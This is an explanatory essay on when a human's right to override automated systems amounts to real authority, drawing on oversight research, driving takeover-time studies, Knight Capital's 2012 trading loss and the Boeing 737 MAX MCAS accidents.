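# When a Human's Right to Override a Machine Is Real Authority

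## The difference between a formal and a real power to override

Many automated systems have a *supervisor*, a person who watches the system and has the right to override it. An *override* is any human act that stops, reverses or replaces an automated system's action or proposed action. For example, a pilot can disconnect an autopilot, and a radiologist can rewrite a report drafted by software. Employers and lawmakers often treat the right to override as a safeguard because they expect the supervisor to catch the machine's mistakes, but whether the supervisor can do so depends on much more than having the right.

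In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods, a researcher at Westinghouse, described a hypothetical computer consultant. The user starts a session, supplies the data the program asks for, and receives a solution, perhaps with a justification. The user can accept the solution or override it. The program's designers judge it by whether its solutions are usually correct. The user remains responsible for the outcome and may, in principle, reject any solution. Woods asked, "does the user really have the authority to override machine output in practice?"

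Woods saw two likely outcomes. Some users would always reject the machine's output, finding or inventing reasons to think it unreliable if necessary. Others would stop making decisions altogether, because, Woods argued, a user may never override the machine, whatever the circumstances, if the consequences of a mistaken override are too serious for that user. In both outcomes, the user's decision no longer depends on the case.

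Part of the problem is that the person's only practical options are to accept or reject the machine's answer. Woods quoted a remark about designers of integrated circuits, who could either let a program lay out the whole chip or do it all by hand. When the program left five wires unconnected, the engineer had to fix them without knowing why it had placed anything where it did, and so had to rethink the problem from the beginning. Woods ran no experiment on his hypothetical consultant, but he cited reports of the same difficulty among users of simpler decision aids and operators of automated industrial plants, and modelling work in which a person and a machine together did worse than the machine alone. He also asked how well people can tell good machine output from bad, and whether they keep the skill to do it.

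A person has *formal authority* when a rule, procedure or interface gives them the right to override a machine. They have *real authority* when they can use that right so that outcomes change when they should. A user who rejects everything changes many outcomes but lacks real authority, because they reject the good solutions along with the bad.

A person can have either power without the other. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) describe a study of a nuclear power plant whose managers demanded word-for-word compliance with written procedures after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. The procedures had gaps and sometimes contradicted one another, so the workers quietly adapted them, "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said" as one put it. They had some real control over the work but no formal right to it. People who work with a machine expert can have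 the formal right without the real control. Woods and colleagues argue that a program that controls the course of problem-solving takes over effective authority, even if everyone describes its output as advice.

### Why the better-informed party decides

Economists drew a similar distinction when studying firms. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior can keep formal authority but lose real authority without doing anything foolish.

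A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Investigating takes effort, and the superior has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, while the subordinate has probability *e*. The superior's best project gives the superior a profit of *B*. The subordinate's favourite gives the superior α*B* on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Some projects are so bad that choosing one at random is worse than doing nothing.

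An informed superior picks the best project and ignores the subordinate. An uninformed superior does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since α*B* beats nothing and any substitute would be a blind choice. Before the cost of investigating, the superior can therefore expect

*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B*.

If, for illustration, *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9, the superior has the right to decide in every case but really decides in 20% of them. In 72% the subordinate's proposal goes through, and in the remaining 8% neither knows anything and nothing happens.

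In the model, the superior should keep looking until the marginal cost of looking equals (1 − α*e*)*B*. That quantity shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or more like-minded, so the superior checks such a subordinate less. Overload raises the marginal cost of looking, so a superior with too many matters to watch learns little about each and endorses many poor projects. Urgency also reduces checking. In a version of the model where the superior investigates only after hearing the proposal, checking delays the project. The shorter the project's useful life, the less the superior checks, and if the two parties' interests agree closely enough, the superior approves without checking.

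Much of this still holds when a machine takes the subordinate's place. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to a person and an AI system working on the same decision. The AI finds the right project with probability *E*, without effort. The person can put in effort to find out independently. In the simplest version, where the person makes the final decision, that effort is 1 − β*E*, where β measures how well the AI's choice suits the person. With β at 0.8, the person's effort is 0.6 if the AI succeeds half the time and 0.28 if it succeeds nine times in ten. As the AI improves, the person keeps the right to decide but knows less about the decision. These results follow from assumed incentives, not measurements. They also imply that an organisation can sometimes do better with a less capable AI, because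 its people then put in more effort.

Other parts of the economics apply less well to machines. In a firm, a superior who overrules less gives the subordinate more reason to work. A machine has no effort to withhold, so a supervisor who stops checking it gains no extra effort in return. A firm can also recruit and train people to share its interests, whereas somebody has to specify a machine's objective. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that with commercial AI systems the vendor largely does this, and that the firm using the system cannot undo it. Park also applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to these systems, arguing that a system that sets the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

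Aghion and Tirole's basic model probably differs most from human supervision of a machine in assuming that an informed subordinate's proposal is worth having, on average, even when it is not the best one. A supervisor is there to catch the proposals that are worse than doing nothing, and approving everything may be beneficial on average but still let those through. The superior in the model could also always have learned more with more effort, while a supervisor's screen may not show the relevant fact, or the decision may already be over.

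### The five links of an override

To override a machine, a person must notice a problem, diagnose it, decide what to do, act, and have the act take effect. These steps form the *intervention chain*. Suppose an accounts clerk watches software that pays a company's suppliers. The clerk may cancel any payment until the bank's cut-off at four o'clock. One afternoon the software queues a £19,000 payment for a £1,900 invoice.

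- **Notice.** The clerk has to see that this payment looks odd.
- **Diagnose.** The clerk has to work out that the software misread a decimal point, and that the supplier has not simply sent a larger bill.
- **Decide.** Cancelling a correct payment would annoy the supplier and perhaps incur a late fee, so the clerk has to judge the evidence strong enough.
- **Act.** The clerk has to find the right screen and cancel the right payment.
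- **Take effect.** The bank has to receive the cancellation before the money leaves.

Safety engineers use much the same breakdown. In its IDHEAS-ECA method for estimating human reliability, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) models an operator's task as detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, and adds coordination between teams. The model is based on an NRC review of research in psychology, cognitive science and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The fifth link, the equipment that carries out the operator's response, is easy to forget because no human does it. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for the chemical and oil industries, explicitly requires an alarm system meant to reduce the risk of a major accident to include this equipment, along with the sensors,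 the alarm and the operator's response.

The chain is weaker than any of its links. If each of the five links worked 90% of the time and failed independently, the whole chain would work about 59% of the time. In practice, the links do not fail independently. A clerk who first looks at the queue at 3.58 will, because of that late start, diagnose badly, decide hastily and perhaps cancel too late.

The chain also describes a single pass, but supervision repeats. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, then monitors again to see what the intervention did. In the paper's example, a radiologist finds an error in an AI tool's output, judges it a danger to the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. Someone who oversees the tool over a longer period and across more cases, such as a clinical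 lead, may then suspend it for that kind of case.

### What the supervisor needs

The chain describes what has to happen. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions, all of which the person must meet.

*Causal power* is the ability to change the system or its effects. It excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or supervisor objections that the workplace routinely ignores. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, is still a real one.

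*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would lead to. The supervisor can be unsure about a lot and still know enough.

*Self-control* means that the supervisor can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or tedium can destroy it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Reflexively hitting a stop button, however, counts as self-controlled.

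*Fitting intentions* means that the supervisor wants to reduce the risk. A supervisor may lack this intention because of bad faith or conflicting duties. For example, a recruiter who has to fill posts with the top-ranked candidates and also correct unfair rankings may neglect the corrections.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Their account is conceptual, and they say that matching some of the sixteen factors they list as helping or hindering effectiveness to the four conditions will take considerable empirical work. They compare the conditions with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, and find little in the legal text that corresponds to fitting intentions.

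The four conditions are rather abstract for practical use. An employer can provide epistemic access only through specific changes, such as buying a better display or hiring a second clerk. Six other conditions are more concrete and cover most of the same ground, and each bears on particular links of the chain.

| What the supervisor needs | Links it mainly affects | Condition in Sterz and colleagues | Who mainly holds it |
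|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | All five | Causal power, epistemic access | Machine |
| Sight of the system's state | Notice, diagnose | Epistemic access | Machine |
| Retained skill | Diagnose, act | Epistemic access, causal power | Person |
| Spare attention | Notice, diagnose | Self-control, epistemic access | Person |
| Organisational backing | Decide, take effect | Causal power, fitting intentions | Employer |
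| Freedom from penalties for false alarms | Decide | Fitting intentions | Employer |

The clerk can fail if any one of them is missing. The software may queue the payment two minutes before the cut-off. The screen may list payments without the invoices behind them. A clerk who has not processed an invoice by hand for three years may no longer know what a normal one looks like, and a clerk with four hundred payments to watch may never reach this one. The finance director may routinely reinstate whatever the clerk cancels. Or the company may dock the clerk's pay for each *false alarm*, an override that turns out to have been unnecessary. Woods expects a user penalized in this way never to override. Sterz and colleagues describe a milder deterrent, in which a supervisor who has to file a report after every override may let the output stand because they expect to have no good explanation to give.

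The last column of the table is a simplification. Sterz and colleagues sort their factors similarly, into the technical design, the individual and the environment, but they put time pressure in the environment. Time pressure appears under the machine here because the machine's speed, and how early it gives any sign of trouble, determine the most time available. An employer can still shorten that time by demanding a faster pace.

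Skill and attention are the clerk's own, but they depend on the employer, who decides how often the clerk practises and how many payments the clerk must watch. The will to do the job well also depends partly on how others arrange the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers cannot stop an ill-intentioned supervisor, but that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Gaube and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which productivity targets reward people for accepting AI output quickly. So a supervisor who lacks real authority can seldom get it by trying harder, and an instruction to be vigilant changes few of the conditions in the table.

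## Time to act

A supervisor's *time budget* runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last moment at which an override still works. The whole intervention chain has to fit inside it:

time budget > time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + time for the act to take effect

Because the terms on the right add up, a supervisor can be quick at four of the steps and still fail because of the fifth. Suppose the accounts clerk's software queues the mistaken £19,000 payment at ten to four, ten minutes before the bank's cut-off. The clerk needs three minutes to work out what went wrong, one to decide and one to cancel, and the bank needs one more to process the cancellation. That leaves four minutes to notice the payment. If the clerk looks at the queue every fifteen minutes, the chance of looking in time is 4 in 15, or about 27%. Diagnosing the problem twice as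 fast would raise the chance only to about 37%, while looking every five minutes would raise it to 80%.

Designers who rely on a person have to assume how long that person will take to respond, as Boeing did when it assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond to a fault within four seconds. The average response time is a poor choice for this assumption.

### Why the slow responders matter most

Response times have a lower limit, since nobody reacts instantly, but no obvious upper one. A few people take far longer than the rest, so the distribution has a long tail on the right. A common model for this is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If the median time is *m* and the logarithm has a standard deviation of σ, the share of people who respond within a budget *b* is

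Φ(ln(*b*/*m*) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function behind standard probability tables.

If response times are lognormal with a median of 4 seconds and a σ of 0.6, one response in four comes too late for a 6-second budget, even though the average response takes only about 4.8 seconds. This follows from ln(6/4)/0.6 = 0.68, which corresponds to 75% of responses arriving in time. A 10-second budget covers about 94%. Covering 99% takes about 16 seconds, and 99.9% takes about 26, more than six times the median.

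Reducing the spread can help more than speeding up the typical person. With the 6-second budget, cutting the median from 4 seconds to 3 raises the success rate from 75% to 88%. Halving σ while keeping the median at 4 seconds raises it to 91%.

These numbers are illustrative, but their pattern is realistic. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. The average times in those studies fitted a lognormal curve better than a normal one. Conditions with longer average times also tended to have a wider spread (correlation 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more. Published averages may also be too low because they leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data cannot show how much time is safe,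 because a crash may result from a response as rare as one in 100,000, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep.

### How quickly drivers take back control

Much of the evidence on this condition comes from studies of driving. In most experiments, a person sits in a simulator while the car drives itself. When the car reaches something it cannot handle, often a crash blocking the lane, it gives a *take-over request*, usually a sound and a message. Researchers call the time from the request until the car would crash or reach the limit of its automation the *time budget*. A driver watching the road might see the trouble before the request, but most of these studies simulate a level of automation that allows the driver to look away.

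Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average take-over times from 4,556 participants. They measured from the take-over request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. To find out what affected take-over time, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study. In the table, an asterisk marks rows based on five or fewer studies.

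| Change in conditions | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Driver able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Take-over request instead of none | −0.58 s |
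| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone* | −1.41 s |

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time. In a statistical model that held other conditions fixed, the average take-over time was 2.15 seconds in urgent situations, 2.75 in moderately urgent ones and 3.43 when there was little urgency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position. Take-over time therefore depends partly on how long drivers choose to take, and a short time may only mean that the driver was in danger.

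A longer budget also lengthens the response, which makes the inequality harder to use, but the slower response does not seem to use up all the extra time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed 25 studies, and Zhang and colleagues report the review's averages for the four most common budgets. With 3 seconds available, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average, leaving 1.86. With 7 seconds, they took 3.04, leaving 3.96. The slower response therefore used about half of the extra four seconds. The comparison is rough because it draws on different experiments.

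The effect of a second task on takeover time depends on the task. Holding a device adds more than a second, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that moving the arms back to the controls takes longer than perceiving and processing the warning. Talking adds much less. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), tabulates results from a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues. In light traffic, young drivers took 2.58 seconds to take over with no second task and 2.76 seconds during a phone conversation. In heavy traffic, they took 3.52 seconds even without a conversation.

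It is hard to say how well these times apply to real roads. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the average in the mostly simulated studies. But these were probably the companies' own test drivers, who were watching for trouble. Ordinary owners may be slower than the drivers in the experiments, because they get less practice. Most of the experiments put the same people through several conditions, and drivers were a second faster the second time. An owner who has to take over once a year would be closer to the first attempt every time.

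### Touching the controls and understanding the road

The times above end when the driver does something to the car. Some experiments stop timing even earlier. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, a 2026 study, gave drivers 5 seconds' notice and stopped timing when they pressed a "takeover" button, which a person can do before knowing what is on the road.

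Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, tried to measure the understanding separately. They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway seen from the driver's seat. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a top-down view and marked whether each was going faster or slower than their own. Errors in the number and position of the cars stopped falling at clip lengths of about 7 to 12 seconds, but errors in relative speed were still falling at 20 seconds.

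By comparison, Lu and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which drivers looked up from their task after 0.5 seconds on average, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5, and checked the mirrors after about 3. Drivers can therefore have their hands on the wheel several seconds before they have a reliable picture of the traffic. They may not need all of that information, since braking gently in lane requires less knowledge than changing lanes. But the participants in the clip experiment were aged 20 to 31 and already looking at the screen, and someone who had to put down a tablet first would start later.

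Drivers take even longer to regain steady control. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 37 drivers in a motorway simulator. The automation switched off after six minutes in one drive, and in another when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more. In both, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, although after the first 10 seconds or so their steering was steadier following the predictable, timed switch-off. The car therefore remains under poor control well after the usual measurement has ended. An unsteady driver can still avoid an obstacle, so these figures do not mean that every take-over needs 40 seconds.

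More recent work divides the time budget into take-over time and a *buffer*, the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver's first deliberate input. In the experiments Liang and colleagues reviewed, the recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to take over and the recommended buffer was 6 seconds, so the take-over accounted for less than a third of the total.

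*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tested how much buffer drivers want. Each of the 57 participants took control from the car nine times at 100 km/h, always with 7 seconds before they would hit a crash ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task, in which drivers watched a moving box and pressed a button whenever it returned to an earlier position. All the drivers avoided the crash. Heavier traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and closer calls. A harder memory task also led to closer calls and made drivers feel less safe, but had no clear effect on braking or steering.

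Performance was best with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. But because the budget was always 7 seconds, drivers had a 6-second buffer only if they took over within one second. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of having more time from that of being a quick driver. The drivers' stated preferences are more informative on this point. On the researchers' fitted line, a driver who took 3 seconds to take over wanted about 8.7 seconds in total. That preference reflects comfort as well as safety, and the drivers knew that the request would arrive within about a minute.

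The speed and quality of a take-over also seem to depend on different things. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 take-overs using the same simulator set-up. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded faster, especially in their reflexive responses. How well they then drove depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can do and what the task demands. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) accordingly treats take-over time as an informative but incomplete measure. Its experiment put drivers through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving, compared with 30 to 60 seconds in the two simulator studies by Liang's group.

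How much of this a supervisor needs to understand depends on the override. A driver has to steer somewhere, so they need a fairly complete diagnosis. A person with a stop button may only need to know that something is wrong and that the button will stop it, though even that can take too long to establish.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million because its staff could not quickly find out what was going wrong in its trading system. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

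Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. Knight had written new router code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting that day. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting elsewhere without retesting the old function, so Power Peg now had no way to stop.

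When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. By then, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

The first sign of trouble had come much earlier, at about 8:01, when an internal system began sending a group of employees 97 emails that identified the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Knight therefore had nearly an hour and a half to prevent any loss, but no one noticed the problem in that time.

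After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to orders. But the account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits on each account, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that would stop orders.

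The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They misdiagnosed it and tried to override the system by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the failure larger, because those servers then also began to run Power Peg.

The SEC found that Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, though nothing in its findings suggests that they lacked the right to disconnect the router. Without that guidance, they tried to identify and repair the fault first. Disconnecting the router would have disrupted service to waiting customers, and it handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. But the losses averaged about $10 million a minute, and a rule to disconnect first would have let staff stop them before doing most of the diagnosis. The findings do not show how much of the 45 minutes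 each step took. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

### Making the budget larger

People can get only so much faster, so changing the machine often brings bigger gains. One option is to warn drivers earlier, and Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles. At 100 km/h, the car must detect a problem 194 metres away to give a 7-second warning, and 333 metres away to give a 12-second one. Predictions made from further away are usually less certain, so earlier warnings will tend to include more unnecessary ones. Even a correct warning can come too early. A review by Liang and colleagues cites research suggesting that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The review also found that once the warning time is long enough, adding more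 improves safety little and makes the take-over less efficient.

If nothing physical forces the pace, the machine can wait before it acts. The clerk's software could hold every payment for two hours, and some software pauses an AI agent before it acts for the same reason. This mainly delays actions that were right. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, 999 suppliers wait so that the clerk can catch the error. In share trading, prices may move during even a short wait. A car cannot wait, but it can slow down. Halving its speed doubles the time before it reaches a stationary obstacle, but also delays the traffic behind. Waiting also achieves nothing unless somebody checks during the wait, and at Knight the emails went unread.

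Staged release means letting a new system handle a small share of the work before it handles all of it. A fault then does less damage while people diagnose it. But the organisation gets the benefits later and has to run old and new versions together, which creates opportunities for error. Knight installed its code in stages, on a few servers at a time from 27 July. The exchange's programme did not start until 1 August, so nobody could see during the early stages how the code would handle the programme's orders. Limiting the number of servers would not have been enough either, since the trouble began with one server out of eight. A limit on the total value of the router's trades would have contained it better.

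Making an action reversible moves the last useful moment for an override to after the action. If the bank let the clerk recall a payment until the next morning, a check at five o'clock would still be useful, but the supplier would have to wait until morning to be sure of the money. Reversal can also be expensive. Knight could sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold, but its trades had moved prices, and it lost $460 million on the positions. Software can restore deleted files from backups, which take storage and upkeep, but it cannot make someone forget a message they have read.

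The last remedy is a safe state that the machine reaches without human help. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study, drivers could sleep in a reclined seat while the car drove. When they had to take over, the car raised the seat, sounded a warning and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. After the 30 seconds, the car came to a standstill. A driver who wakes too slowly therefore ends up in a stationary car, which is much safer than an uncontrolled one but still dangerous on a busy motorway. The automation must also be able to stop the car safely in a situation it cannot otherwise handle. This remedy does not suit every machine, since an aircraft in flight cannot pull over.

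For a trading firm, the equivalent is an automatic cut-off. Knight already had one for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, which stopped them when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but it had none for the router. A cut-off set too low will turn away legitimate customers on busy days, and one set too high will act late. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, but they can do it beforehand, when they have time to think.

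## The Boeing 737 MAX: an override procedure pilots could not use in time

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could override the software that brought two of the aircraft down. Thumb switches stopped its inputs, and two more switches on the stand between the seats disconnected it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. The day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely.

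### What the software did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. While designing the aircraft, Boeing found that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose.

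MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust the stabiliser to *trim* the aircraft, so it flies steadily without constant force on the control column. The column moves the elevator, a smaller surface on the stabiliser's trailing edge. When the stabiliser is badly out of position, the pilots have to pull on the column to stay level.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both accident inquiries. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how the original MCAS worked. It became active when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. It then moved the stabiliser nose-down, for about 10 seconds at a time in the accidents. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any moment with the thumb switches on the control wheel. But MCAS started again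 five seconds later if the measured angle was still too high, and with a faulty sensor that angle might never come down.

The lasting override was the *runaway stabiliser* procedure. Pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle if they are on, move two switches to CUTOUT, and then trim by hand. The cutout switches disconnect the electric trim motor, so they disable the pilots' thumb switches as well as the software. The pilots can then move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel beside their seats.

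Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Boeing had built an earlier MCAS more cautiously, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. On the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, MCAS used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the stick. The MAX version had none of these protections. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft's certification, Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

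### Pilots as the backup

Boeing had to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not. The scale for such hazards runs from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. The NTSB lists four assumptions behind its assessment, which Boeing used across all its models and which FAA guidance allowed:

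- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted input and can counter it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve any extra force on the controls, for example by re-trimming.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing also concluded that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it.

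The House committee notes that, because of the rating, the design did not need a second sensor and relied on the assumed pilot response instead. After the first crash, Boeing officials similarly told American Airlines pilots that MCAS and a trained pilot were both part of the system. Yet hardly any pilots knew that MCAS existed, because Boeing had asked the FAA for permission to remove it from the flight manual and the FAA had agreed. The officials argued that the procedure is the same whatever moves the stabiliser. That is reasonable, but the pilot must first recognise the movement as a runaway.

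Boeing used a simulator to test whether pilots would recognise unwanted stabiliser movement. It moved the stabiliser directly, at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would. The test pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the pilots' response to the movement regardless of the cause, so it did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

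Besides triggering MCAS, the faulty sensor on all three flights set off the *stick shaker*, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The shaker started around take-off, before MCAS activated. The crews therefore had to identify a trim problem amid signs of a stall and of unreliable instruments, which call for other procedures. MCAS also moved the stabiliser in bursts and stopped whenever a pilot trimmed against it, so it did not look much like the continuous runaway that Boeing expected pilots to recognise.

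Boeing's engineers discussed a sensor fault at a meeting in June 2016. According to minutes that the House committee obtained, they concluded that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to the fault, that MCAS was small in comparison, and that no redesign was needed. They treated the other alerts as a reason to worry less about MCAS, but those alerts made MCAS harder for the crews to identify. That month, an engineer warned that a pilot could fight MCAS's inputs and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", though he did not consider this a safety issue. Boeing decided that repeated activations were no worse than a single one.

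### Four seconds or ten

Boeing's four-second assumption matched the one in FAA guidance on a runaway stabiliser. The House committee found evidence from early in the programme that some pilots would take longer. On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about simulator sessions in which the stabiliser ran away during a tightening turn. One test pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch and found the result catastrophic. The engineer asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would not recognise the problem quickly enough, and so rate the hazard as catastrophic.

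Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents from 2015 to 2018. The documents gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and described a reaction slower than 10 seconds as catastrophic because the crew could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of sharing these documents with the FAA. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved MCAS, said he had not known about the 10-second result, that MCAS relied on one sensor, or that it could activate repeatedly.

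John Hamilton, chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, explained the test at a House hearing in October 2019 (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019). He said Boeing had looked at a reaction time of 10 seconds, but that pilots typically reacted in four seconds when Boeing tested the failure in a simulator. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, called four seconds a longstanding industry assumption.

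Hamilton's wording suggests that Boeing chose 10 seconds as a case to examine, and the internal documents call it a "slow reaction time scenario". But the 2012 email describes an actual pilot who was slow. Either way, Boeing knew that such a delay could destroy the aircraft. The typical reaction time is a poor measure of that risk, which comes from the slowest pilots.

Two pilots are too few to show how common slow responses are, and the accidents did not happen in a tightening turn. But after the 2012 test, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, to as much as 2.5 degrees in about 10 seconds. At that rate, a pilot who reacts after four seconds has about one degree to undo, and one who reacts after 10 has the full 2.5. Test pilots then reassessed the hazard in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same rating.

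The pilots in the accidents took longer than four seconds. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, told the hearing that the Indonesian report on Lion Air 610 gave a reaction time of eight seconds. On Ethiopian 302, the NTSB puts the captain's first trim input about 12 seconds after the start of a nine-second MCAS movement. He may have been pulling on the column before that. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to a failure.

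Gates reported in *737 Max engineer didn't know details of flight control system* that Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told congressional investigators that the only error had been the assumption about how pilots would react. This understates the error, because the same assumption had justified a design in which one broken sensor could start the sequence.

### Three crews with the same fault

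The intervention chain broke at a different point in each accident.

| Link | Lion Air, Denpasar to Jakarta, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Crew saw the aircraft trimming itself nose-down | Crew countered each nose-down input | Captain countered two nose-down inputs |
| Diagnose | Yes, with a third pilot's help | No | Yes, well enough to choose the cutout |
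| Decide | Use the cutout | Keep trimming back | Use the cutout |
| Act | Cutout, then trim by hand | Thumb switches, more than 20 times | Cutout, with the aircraft still out of trim |
| Take effect | Yes, until landing | For about five seconds each time | Stopped MCAS, but the crew could not restore the trim |

On the flight from Denpasar to Jakarta, the captain's angle-of-attack sensor, which a mechanic had fitted just before the flight, read about 20 degrees higher than the first officer's. The stick shaker ran the whole way. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds and they trimmed it back up. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The House committee credits a third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, with recognising the problem and telling the others what to do.

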